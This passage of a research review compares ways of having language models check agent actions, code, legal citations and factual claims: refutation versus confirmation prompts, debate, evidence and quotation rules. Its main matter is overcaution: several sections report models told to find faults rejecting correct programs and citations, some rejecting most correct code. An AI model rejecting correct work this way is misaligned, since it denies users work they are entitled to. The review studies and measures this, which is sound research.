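| Confirmation | 76.0% | 72.6% | 3.4 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 0.1 | |

Looking for what might be wrong with a claim while investigating it worked as well as looking for what had to be right. Writing these points down before investigating helped both approaches, and refutation worked better only with this step.

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that models that raise and check concerns in one go tend to raise only the concerns they expect to resolve easily. A list fixed in advance prevents this, because the model has to rule on every item, including the difficult ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate three parts of the procedure: the model puts its points in writing, does so before it sees new evidence, and then has to give a verdict on each. Any one of these might account for most of the effect.

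A perfect checker would list the same points and reach the same verdicts whether it looked for evidence for a claim or against it. In the example of the dinner bill, the suspicion "someone on the guest list did not attend" is the negation of the condition "everyone on the guest list attended", and the same cancelled invitation settles both. Direction can matter for real models because it can change which points they list. A model asked to list what has to be right will probably include the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, but it may omit attendance. If so, the refutation prompt helps by bringing up conditions the model would otherwise miss, and a confirmation prompt that asked about unstated assumptions might achieve much the same.

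The numbers are also uncertain. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for the four versions, but in the main experiment, three runs of BlackSwan with thinking off had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If each figure in the table comes from a single run with that much spread, the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a 5.6-point advantage could easily be luck. If each figure is an average of three runs, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.4 points, and luck is a less likely explanation.

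Most of BlackSwan's advantage over an unchecked agent does not depend on refutation. With thinking turned off, the unchecked agent completed 48.0% of the challenge tasks. The weakest of the four versions, which looked for confirmation and fixed nothing in advance, completed 72.6%. That gain of 24.6 percentage points is nearly three-quarters of the full improvement, although the unchecked agent also started from a different prompt. Some of the gain will be due to checking itself, and some to the table of operations, the rule about documentation and the final question about undone work.

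Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they tested parts of ACCORD separately. With GPT-5-mini, the full system raised completion of the challenge tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. But without any checker, the agent reached 60.4% when given two added instructions, to explore the applications first and to inspect content instead of guessing it. The confirmation check added 2.2 points on the challenge tasks and 6.0 on the normal ones. In both systems, much of the benefit came from making the agent gather information before it acted.

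### Burden of proof or amount of evidence?

Oh and colleagues' second explanation for BlackSwan's lead is that the two checks place the burden of proof differently. ACCORD approves an action unless an observation shows a violation, so the burden is on the objection. They say BlackSwan puts the burden on the action, which has to survive attempts to refute it.

BlackSwan also runs the code unless a suspicion is confirmed, so both systems let the action through when the evidence is inconclusive. BlackSwan's decision rule therefore does not place the burden of proof on the action. That would require blocking the action until every suspicion had been dismissed.

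The two checkers differ in how much evidence they gather before applying the rule. On tasks that the agent eventually completed, the BlackSwan checker averaged 0.76 new look-ups per check (ones the agent had not already made), and the ACCORD checker averaged 0.33. On tasks that failed, BlackSwan's figure rose to 0.91 and ACCORD's fell to 0.26. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures and 11.3% of BlackSwan's, the checker never looked at the application where the mistake occurred.

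The prompts alone may explain this. ACCORD's prompt tells the checker that it can trust what the agent has already printed and should look up only what is missing or ambiguous. BlackSwan's prompt tells the checker to keep going until it has concrete evidence or no useful look-up remains. The limits that Oh and colleagues set for their version of ACCORD do not explain the difference. They allowed five rounds of look-ups per check, but in one run on the challenge tasks the checker used all five in only 9 of 2,916 checks, and it nearly always stopped because it judged that it had enough evidence.

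One way to test whether the amount of evidence explains the gap would be to instruct a confirmation checker to search as persistently as BlackSwan's does. The four-version experiment comes closest to this test because all four versions are variants of BlackSwan, and it found a gap of at most 5.6 points between looking for evidence against a claim and looking for evidence for it. It is quite possible that suspicions help because they make the checker look in places it otherwise wouldn't, in which case the direction of the search and the amount of evidence describe the same effect.

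The rejection rates differ even more, at 54.4% of checked actions for BlackSwan and 8.4% for ACCORD. Oh and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected actions were correct, so the higher rate does not show that BlackSwan is more accurate. Rejections of the final action, with which the agent declares the task finished, are more informative. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, whereas ACCORD rejected it less often in failed tasks (1.8%) than in successful ones (4.1%). Still, BlackSwan accepted the final action in about four-fifths of the failed tasks.

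BlackSwan's check of the final action probably also explains a result that Oh and colleagues found surprising. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, its largest absolute improvement. Checking proposed actions should do little about omissions, since an action that the agent never proposes cannot be checked. But BlackSwan's prompt for the final action includes a direct question about what remains undone, whereas ACCORD checks the final action with the same general list of questions it uses for every other action.

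### From actions to claims

The effect may be smaller when the claim being checked is a sentence in a summary. An agent in AppWorld can always open another mailbox, so a good suspicion leads to new evidence, whereas a model checking a summary of a short report usually has the whole report from the start. False rejections also do less harm in AppWorld, because the agent redrafts the action using the findings and can propose the same action again. In a summary, a false rejection may permanently delete a correct line.

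When the source is a large collection, a claim checker has to decide where to look, and whether it searches for evidence for or against the claim could affect what it finds. Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested this in *Contradiction to Consensus* by searching for each claim and also for its negation. A model wrote the negation, the program ran both searches, and another model judged the original claim on the combined evidence. They compared this method with a search for the claim alone 60 times, once for each combination of four sets of claims about science, health and politics, five models, and three sources (Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google).

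Accuracy rose in 44 of the 60 comparisons, but the median change was a gain of only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved most consistently with Google, rising in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest change, a 20-point drop for one model with Wikipedia, is probably a misprint, because the same row of figures appears under a different dataset.

It is hard to attribute the small gains to counterevidence, because the model's "negations" do not always contradict the original claim. The model turned the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency increases homocysteine, a substance in the blood, into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both can be true. It turned the claim that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight into the statement that 95% is not, which is equivalent. Searches like these work as paraphrases, and a second search with different wording might help just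 as much, but the study does not include that control. The later steps also favour the original claim, because the program ranks evidence by similarity to that claim and then prompts the judge to decide whether the facts entail it. The study therefore tests a wider search in which the judge still looks for confirmation.

In formal mathematics, a claim has an exact negation, which a program can try to prove. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) describes a system that did this for TLA+, a language for specifying software and proving that it behaves correctly. A language model breaks a theorem into simpler sub-claims. Automatic provers check that the sub-claims together imply the theorem, and the system then proves each one. Zhou and Tripakis added a refutation check that tried to prove the negation of every sub-claim and rejected the whole breakdown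 if it succeeded. On their benchmark of 119 theorems, this check found no invalid sub-claims beyond those the existing checks had already caught.

They suggest that the models rarely produced plainly false sub-claims, or that the existing checks were enough. The second explanation is strong here because the system accepts nothing without a proof. A false sub-claim may pass the test of whether the sub-claims imply the theorem, since false premises can imply anything, but it will fail at the next stage, where the system has to prove it. Refutation could at best have saved time by exposing it earlier. The provers may also have missed some false sub-claims. To refute a statement about all numbers, they have to find an exception, and in one case they could not even derive a theorem from its own contrapositive within the time limit. The null result is weak evidence about checks that rely on a model's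 opinion instead of a proof.

### Arguing both sides

Some systems look for evidence both for and against a claim, then weigh the results. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, by Lo, Shalin and colleagues, presents one called CARP, in which one team of language models argues for a claim and another argues against it. Each team reads the other's statements and may change its position if it explains why. A separate model then gives the verdict.

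Removing both debate teams from CARP lowered its macro-F1 by 1.5 to 2.7 points on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from two to four Wikipedia articles, and by 3.2 points on part of FEVEROUS, another set of claims about Wikipedia. The debate as a whole therefore gave a modest benefit. Lo and colleagues did not test CARP with only one team, so the results don't show how much of that benefit came from the refutation team rather than the other team, the extra model calls or the exchange of arguments.

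CARP has no "undecided" verdict and counts a claim without conclusive support as refuted, so unlike BlackSwan and ACCORD, it places the burden of proof on the claim being checked. When Lo and colleagues removed the documents and had the models rely on their own knowledge, CARP made more false rejections than false acceptances. They attribute this to the final judge, which tended to choose "refuted" when the models disagreed.

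Allen and colleagues gained about six points in macro-F1 by asking one model separately for verification and refutation, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. The two-sided method gave a verdict on only 50% to 59% of the statements and was scored only on those, while the single judgement was scored on all of them. Abstaining on hard cases will raise almost any system's score. The second prompt also roughly doubled the time and the number of tokens.

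The separate answers to the two prompts show more than the combined score. Half of the statements in each test set were true. The larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best) said they could verify 51% of the statements from one benchmark and 54% from the other, close to the share that was true. But they said they could refute 68% and 67%. Even if those included every false statement, the models also claimed to refute at least a third of the true ones.

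About 30% of the statements were both verified and refuted by the same model. The rate varied a good deal between developers. In one set of results, it was 59% for GPT models and about 20% for Claude models. The models did not have to quote anything, so they could invent objections without penalty.

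## Why do models that are told to find faults reject correct work?

Asking a model to find faults seems to make it reject work on less evidence, and most set-ups don't test whether its objections are real. How much correct work is rejected depends heavily on the model. In the best-known study, GPT-4o rejected most of the correct programs it saw when it also had to explain and repair any fault. Current models given the same prompt rejected about 6%.

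### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 short Python programs, half correct and half buggy. Each came with a written description of what it should do, and the model had to judge, without running the program, whether it met the description. The programs came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of small programming tasks, and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithms with known bugs.

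The first of three prompts required only a yes or a no, and the second also required a short explanation. The third required a verdict, followed by an explanation and a corrected program only if the verdict was no. No prompt required the model to assume a bug or quote a counterexample, so the study doesn't directly test either part of refutation-oriented verification. It tests the effect of requiring a checker to justify a rejection and repair the fault.

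The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
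| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero.

The longest prompt raised false rejections for every model on every benchmark, by 3.8 to 52.0 percentage points. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect. It lowered false rejections in six of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, including all three for Mistral. But Mistral's false acceptances on HumanEval also rose, from 6.7% to 14.6%.

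All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so a model that follows instructions and does not reason beforehand gives its verdict before it starts to explain. Writing the explanation therefore can't have caused it to reject the program, and the request for an explanation must have shifted the verdict. In the longest prompt, two of the three steps apply only if the verdict is no, and a model may treat this as a hint that a no is expected.

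GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account. Jin and Chen used another GPT-4o call to compare each verdict with its explanation, and it found 61 conflicts. In 93% of them, the model had rejected the program and then described it as correct.

### Newer models and errors in the answer key

Several of these models are now old. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave the same programs and prompts to six current models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the longest prompt and the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results. The newer models probably explain most of the difference, although the two experiments also used different sampling settings.

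Benchmark errors explain much of what was left. The tests released with MBPP define their checks but never run them, so they cannot expose a wrong answer. The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 distinct tasks, and one wrong label can count against a model several times. Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. On the remaining programs, which included Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, the longest prompt raised false rejections by 5.4 points, from roughly 10%.

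Farrag then searched for inputs that would break the programs labeled correct that reviewers had rejected under the longest prompt, and found that 79 of them were defective. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag did not look for hidden defects in programs that every reviewer had accepted.

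Even 5.9% matters when most of the work is correct. Suppose a developer submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At Farrag's rates, a model given the longest prompt would reject about 15, including about five correct ones. The developer would also get about nine fixes that pass the tests. That is probably worthwhile if a person reads the reviews, but less so if a program deletes or rewrites whatever the model rejects.

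Some current models still reject far more correct work. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 benchmark on which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

### Objections that nobody can test

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given. The largest group, 48.2%, made broad charges that the program's logic was wrong or that a step was missing, often without an example to test the charge. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the description did not contain. Mistaken claims about boundary cases, such as that the program used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the description 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections were probably justified, given the defects that Farrag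 later found, but Jin and Chen counted them all as false.

A model can make a vague charge of faulty logic because nothing in the prompt forces it to be specific. Jin and Chen suggest, but did not test, requiring a reviewer to cite the exact clause of the description that the program violates and give an input for which the output is wrong. This is close to the quotation rule, with the description as the quoted source and the program's behaviour as additional evidence.

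The effect of requiring a quotation depends heavily on what the reviewer has to quote. In an invented example, the description reads "Return the average of a list of numbers" and the program divides the sum of the list by its length. A reviewer could quote the division and object that an empty list would cause an error. The quotation is accurate and the error is real, but the description doesn't mention empty lists. A rule that accepts any quotation from the program would allow this objection. If the reviewer had to quote the violated requirement instead, it would have nothing to quote. It could still misread a real requirement that it quotes, so the conflict test is also needed.

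*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI code critic from the GPT-4 family, trained to review code written by ChatGPT. It attached each comment to a passage quoted from the code. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by rewarding longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. The critiques contained fewer invented bugs after people edited them.

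### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen tested another way to check a model's objections. If a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The filter upholds the rejection if the original fails and the fix passes. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and behave the same way, since the fix then repaired nothing. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and lets the model judge again, at most twice.

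Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by no more than 2.5 points for any model on any benchmark.

These results are probably too favourable. The filter uses the same tests that are meant to establish which programs are correct, and a developer who already has such tests could run them without asking a model. On MBPP, the released tests could not fail a program for a wrong answer, so they would have helped to overturn rejections whether or not the program worked. When Farrag reran the filter with tests the reviewers had not seen, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, about a third. Some of the other 133 rejections were probably right, because Farrag made this count before correcting the labels of the 79 defective programs.

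### Stricter checks of legal citations

More demanding prompts raise false alarms outside programming too. *Is this Citation on Point?*, which showed how readily models accept a citation to the wrong page of a court case, also tested a stricter prompt. It told the model to check that any quoted words appear on the cited page and that this page supports the point rather than only discussing the same topic. The prompt made the confirmation check stricter but did not require the model to search for counterevidence or quote any before rejecting a citation.

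All fourteen model configurations caught more of the wrong pages, by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, but they also rejected more of the good citations, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms rose the most, from 12.0% to 36.7% on legal briefs. On the same briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 77.3% of the wrong pages instead of 54.0%, and its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

The paper concludes that the prompt made models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". This is too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, and in 24 of the 28 comparisons the percentage of errors caught rose more than the percentage of correct citations wrongly flagged. But the two percentages apply to very different numbers of citations. If 5 of the 100 citations in a brief point to the wrong page, then at GPT-5's rates the stricter prompt would, on average, catch 0.7 more of the five and wrongly flag nearly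 eight more of the other 95.

Some of these false alarms may be real errors, as in the programming study, because the labels are based on the assumption that every citation in the original documents was good. When three legal analysts checked a small sample of original and altered citations, they agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time.

### Judges that accept too readily

Models can also have the opposite bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked fourteen models to judge comments that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. The bias is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than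 92% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments of any judge, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Combining judges helped a little. Rejecting a comment when at least four of the fourteen judges rejected it caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones, whereas a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all fourteen judges.

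*Judging the Judges* (2024) had measured a similar tendency earlier. It treats a judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guessing, then estimates how often it guesses "correct". The estimates were 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B, so both usually accepted an answer when guessing. JudgeLM-7B leaned towards rejection, with an estimate of 0.19.

The comments in Jain and colleagues' study were criticisms of code, so a judge that accepted an invalid comment was usually endorsing a mistaken claim of a fault or an incorrect fix. Agreeing too readily with the critic therefore has the same result as judging the program too harshly, because both let an unfounded objection stand. The same risk exists in any system where one model call proposes objections and another reviews them, since the second call may approve whatever the first one finds.

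A program that checks whether quoted code exists would have caught only some of the invalid comments. Human experts labelled the comments of six models, and 91 of the 453 invalid ones referred to code that did not exist. The other 362 made incorrect suggestions without inventing code, so the program would probably have passed most of them.

### How prompt, task and model decide which bias dominates

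Both biases could arise because models tend to go along with what a prompt presupposes. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for a repair, which suggests that something is broken. The prompt in *Beyond Consensus* presents the comments as a teaching assistant's work, and its worked example shows the judge accepting one. The prompt also warns that the comments may be invalid, but the warning was apparently not enough. Farrag also suggests that assistants may edit correct code because they tend to agree with the premise of a request. None of these studies changed only the premise, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

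The task matters because some errors are easier to overlook and some objections are easier to invent. With the ordinary prompt, models in the legal study caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 83% of citations to the wrong page of the right case, since a page about the same dispute looks like support. With code, a reviewer can nearly always find an objection by imagining an unusual input that the description does not cover.

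Models also differ when they get the same task and prompt. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models questions with images in which something was missing, contradictory or unclear. The prompts did not mention that anything might be wrong, and on average the models pointed out the problem in 33.2% of cases. The study also tested seven of the models on 639 sound questions, where false alarm rates ranged from 0.9% to 21.8%. In this comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B flagged 58.8% of the flawed questions and 18.8% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 39.6% of the flawed questions and 1.6% of the sound ones.

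Models sometimes notice a problem without reporting it. In the five models whose reasoning Li and colleagues could read, 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning never appeared in the final answer. A prompt that asks for faults might get models to report some of these problems, and the extra rejections would then include real errors that they had already found. The benchmark did not test this.

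A model can catch more errors without rejecting more correct work. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, asked five older models to explain database queries and flag any mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 caught 68% of the faulty queries and wrongly flagged 7 of the 15 correct ones. The DeepSeek reasoning model offered through the company's own service caught 89% and flagged none of the correct ones. The difference in faults caught was statistically significant, but with so few correct queries, the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

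## Does requiring a quotation make rejections more reliable?

Verdicts seem somewhat more reliable when the checker must give evidence for them, but this requirement also makes it lose some correct verdicts. No study has isolated the effect of requiring a quotation only for rejections. The closest experiments either required quotations for every verdict or accepted something looser than a quotation.

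### Training a detector to quote

Huang and colleagues, who use the LCS ratio to score quotations, first examined the mistakes of existing hallucination detectors. These detectors compare a text with its source, reason step by step and mark the passages that the source does not support. In some cases, the marked passages had no overlap with those marked by human annotators. In these failures, the reasoning quoted nothing from the source about 20 percentage points more often than in the other cases. This is only a correlation, and difficult cases may cause both the missing quotations and the failures. For example, if the source contains nothing on a point, there is little to quote, and the error may also be harder to see.

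Huang and colleagues then told four models to quote the most relevant passage at every step before judging. They tested the models on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which annotators marked the unsupported stretches of model-written summaries, answers and articles. Precision is the share of the text the model marked that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the text the annotators marked that the model also marked, and span F1 combines the two. Each cell gives the score without the instruction to quote, then the score with it.

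| Model | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2 → 35.9 | 32.0 → 40.8 | 33.7 → 38.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.6 → 34.2 | 67.6 → 69.3 | 44.5 → 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 → 30.5 | 71.2 → 74.4 | 42.2 → 43.2 |
| o3 | 43.2 → 44.1 | 63.0 → 64.0 | 51.2 → 52.1 |

Precision, which measures how reliable the rejections are, changed by less than one point for every model. Most of the improvement came from recall, meaning the models found more of the unsupported text.

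A prompt cannot guarantee that a model quotes faithfully, so Huang and colleagues also trained detectors with a reward for doing so:

reward = span F1 − penalty

If neither the model nor the annotators mark anything, the first term is 1. The penalty is 0.5 if any step of the reasoning lacks a quotation. Otherwise it is the average, over all quotations, of 1 minus the LCS ratio. Suppose a detector reaches a span F1 of 0.8 and gives two quotations, one exact and one with a ratio of 0.7. The penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 0.65. If one step had no quotation, the reward would fall to 0.3. Oddly, the penalty for wholly invented quotations can be nearly 1, so a model can score higher by quoting nothing.

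The trained detector with 14 billion parameters reached a span F1 of 60.1, compared with 58.3 for the best earlier training method, but the two methods differ in more than the quotations. Huang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter detector with and without the penalty, using the same instructions, which gives a cleaner comparison. It scored 57.5 with the penalty and 54.9 without it. Without the penalty, the longest copied run made up only about 50% to 60% of an average quotation, because the model had started to paraphrase.

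With the penalty, the detector missed 17.8% of the texts that contained a hallucination, down from 23.0% without it. It wrongly flagged 9.1% of clean texts, up from about 8.3% (calculated from the published precision and recall). Enforcing faithful quotation therefore reduced false acceptances and, if anything, slightly raised false rejections, although the quotation rule is mainly meant to reduce false rejections.

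This is probably because the detector had to quote for every verdict. If a model must find a supporting passage before it can approve a line, it will detect when there is none. In one of the paper's examples, an article about a restaurant mentions catering services. The detector quotes the restaurant's list of attributes, which doesn't include catering, and marks the phrase as a hallucination. The quotation rule would not allow this rejection, because a list that omits catering doesn't contradict the claim. The study is good evidence that quoting makes a model read more carefully, but it did not test requiring a contradicting quotation before a rejection.

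### Requiring evidence before changing an answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) sets a condition that applies only to objections. Its system answers short factual questions. A model drafts an answer from web search results, and the system then searches again with the original question and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. In a second call, a model reads everything and either keeps the draft or proposes a replacement with a short snippet of evidence.

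A program then applies fixed rules to the proposal. It keeps the draft if the proposal has no snippet, if the new answer is of the wrong type (for example, a "how many" question needs a number), or if the answer and the snippet share too little wording. The program requires no evidence to keep the draft.

The snippet supports a new answer rather than contradicting the old one, so it is not quite a quoted counterexample. The difference is small when a question has only one correct answer. More importantly, the program never checks that the snippet appears in the search results, so an invented snippet that contained the new answer would pass.

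On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer, the system raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. It changed 5.6% of Claude's answers, or about 240. Of these changes, 180 turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 8 did the reverse. Roughly 2,750 of Claude's drafts were correct, so the system falsely rejected only about 0.3% of them. But it left about eight in nine of the wrong drafts uncorrected.

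The evidence requirement may have had little to do with this. The prompt already included an instruction to change a draft only if the evidence strongly supported another answer, and Huang and Deng do not report how many proposals the rules blocked. They removed the rules in a smaller test on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Claude's score fell from 76.0% to 74.7%, a loss of four questions, while GPT-5's rose from 71.7% to 72.0%, a gain of one. Only asking the models to reconsider gave the same 74.7% and 72.0%. Without reconsidering, they had scored 70.0% and 68.0%, so most of the gain on these questions came from reconsidering. The test also removed all the rules together, so it cannot show whether removing the snippet requirement caused Claude's four-question loss.

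### When a rule discards a correct verdict

In their audit of fact-checking errors, Pavlíček and colleagues measured the harm that evidence rules can do. Their judge gives a verdict on a claim and records whether each passage supports or refutes it, and with what confidence. A program changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless at least one passage agrees with the verdict at a confidence of 0.6 or more. Other rules deal with incomplete coverage, conflicting passages and claims about what someone said. None of these rules checks a verbatim quotation.

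The six-point loss on AVeriTeC comes from a wider audit in which Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from three datasets, using the small, hand-picked collections. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It gave no verdict on 15 of these claims. It reached a verdict on the other 18, ten of them correctly, but the rules overturned all 18.

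The other eight include the Labor Day verdict, in which the judge's entry contradicted its own reasoning. The negative word "incapable" in the claim may have caused the contradiction. The rule detected a real inconsistency but could only void the verdict. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have given the right answer. In a separate test with ten judges, the verdict contradicted the assessments 27 times, and the assessments were right in 19 of those cases. When a program finds such a mismatch, recomputing the verdict from the assessments or asking the judge again would be better than discarding the verdict.

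The six-point loss overstates the harm of asking for evidence, because one badly designed rule caused most of it. If a claim contained a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared", a second model call had to confirm that the passages showed who said what and when. This review voided ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" was reviewed because the program misidentified "states" as a verb. The rule most similar to the quotation rule, which required a matching passage, voided nine verdicts, three of them correct. Two of those three involved claims that needed two passages, and the judge had marked each passage as partial support, so neither was enough on its own.

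Some of the judge's abstentions are also debatable. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, while the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators counted this as a refutation and the judge did not. Strictly speaking, the judge was right, since a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge abstained on the grounds that this did not settle whether the event had happened. A strict quotation rule would produce the same abstentions, which a benchmark would count as errors.

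### Fewer false rejections, more false acceptances

When a program applies the quotation rule to finished verdicts, it can void rejections but never add any. If it voids an unfounded rejection, it prevents a false rejection. If it voids a sound one, it causes a false acceptance. Suppose a checker makes T sound and F unfounded rejections, and the rule voids a share v of the sound ones and a share u of the unfounded ones. The share of the remaining rejections that are sound is then

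T(1 − v) / (T(1 − v) + F(1 − u))

The share of rejections that are sound rises whenever u is greater than v, meaning that the rule voids a larger fraction of unfounded rejections than of sound ones. In an invented example, a checker makes eight sound and eight unfounded rejections, and the rule voids two of the sound ones and six of the unfounded ones. The share of sound rejections rises from 50% to 75%. The rule prevents six false rejections but lets two more wrong claims through, so it is worth having in this example unless a false acceptance does more than three times as much harm as a false rejection.

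Nobody has measured u and v for a plain quotation rule, but the audit allows a rough comparison for its wider set of rules. The counts for AVeriTeC imply that the judge gave 87 verdicts other than "not enough information", of which 68 (78%) were correct. The rules voided 18 of these verdicts, and 59 of the remaining 69 (86%) were correct. The surviving verdicts were more reliable, but total accuracy fell. Results were worse for some models. In the test with ten judges, which did not include the review of reporting verbs, half of the 114 voided verdicts were correct. The net change ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen, depending on how reliably a judge filled in the fields that the program inspected.

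The Tribunal is the closest thing to a test of program-checked quotations. Pavlíček and colleagues gave it and a single judge the same model and the same evidence for 300 claims. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 130 of them, while the judge was right on 121 of the same 166. This small gain in reliability came with 132 abstentions, including 63 on claims that the judge got right. Of the 105 claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the judge rejected 74 and the Tribunal 61, so the Tribunal would let more false claims through if an abstention lets a claim stand. These results are for the whole procedure, including its opposing roles and auditor, so they don't isolate the effect of the quotation rule.

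The Tribunal worked better as an addition to the judge. Using the Tribunal's verdict in the 166 cases where it reached one, and the judge's in the rest, raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. This corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes but replaced 7 of its correct verdicts with wrong ones. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct at a similar cost. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer the quotations, but unlike a majority vote, they leave a record that a person can check.

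Requiring evidence for approvals involves a similar trade-off. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in scientific papers and marks them as supported only if they have enough evidence. Moving from a lenient threshold to the standard one reduced coverage from 84.7% to 77.6% and false support from 10.4% to 6.8%. The stricter threshold lowers false acceptance because the evidence has to support the claim. Under the quotation rule, a stricter threshold would raise false acceptance, since the evidence has to support the objection.

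### Altered, irrelevant and selectively cut quotations

A matching test catches altered quotations, which some models produce more often than others. In Zhang and colleagues' study of clinical answers, all of claude-opus-5's quotations passed the test, but only 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's did. Accurate quotations can also fail. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals appeared word for word in their sources. Some of the rest did not match because the database stored quotation marks with a backslash in front. Under the quotation rule, each such failure could void a sound rejection.

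Irrelevant evidence can be far more common than invented evidence. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had models explain credit card recommendations computed by an optimisation program. For each claim, the model had to list the evidence records, names and numbers it relied on. A program then checked whether the records existed, whether the names and numbers were on the permitted lists, and whether each record was the right type for the claim. For example, a claim that a card's fee is worth paying had to cite the record with the break-even calculation.

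After one round of corrections, every record Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited in 150 explanations existed, but 841 of its roughly 1,840 claims cited no record of the required type. In a smaller rerun with three models, 138 of the 139 claims that failed this test had cited something, so a check that only looked for missing citations would have caught one of them. Some of the failures occurred because the original prompt did not explain which claims needed which records, although the error messages in the correction round did. When three people reviewed 25 of these rejections, the majority agreed with the program on 22.

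In another sample, VerityGate also made errors for purely formal reasons. It rejected four claims that all three reviewers accepted, mainly because of number formats such as "2400.0" where the list had "2400.00". It passed one claim that all three rejected, because the model had left the citation fields empty and the program had nothing to check. VerityGate checks record numbers instead of quotations and applies to every claim, so its error rates do not carry over to the quotation rule. Its results do show that a model that has learned to cite real evidence can still cite the wrong evidence.

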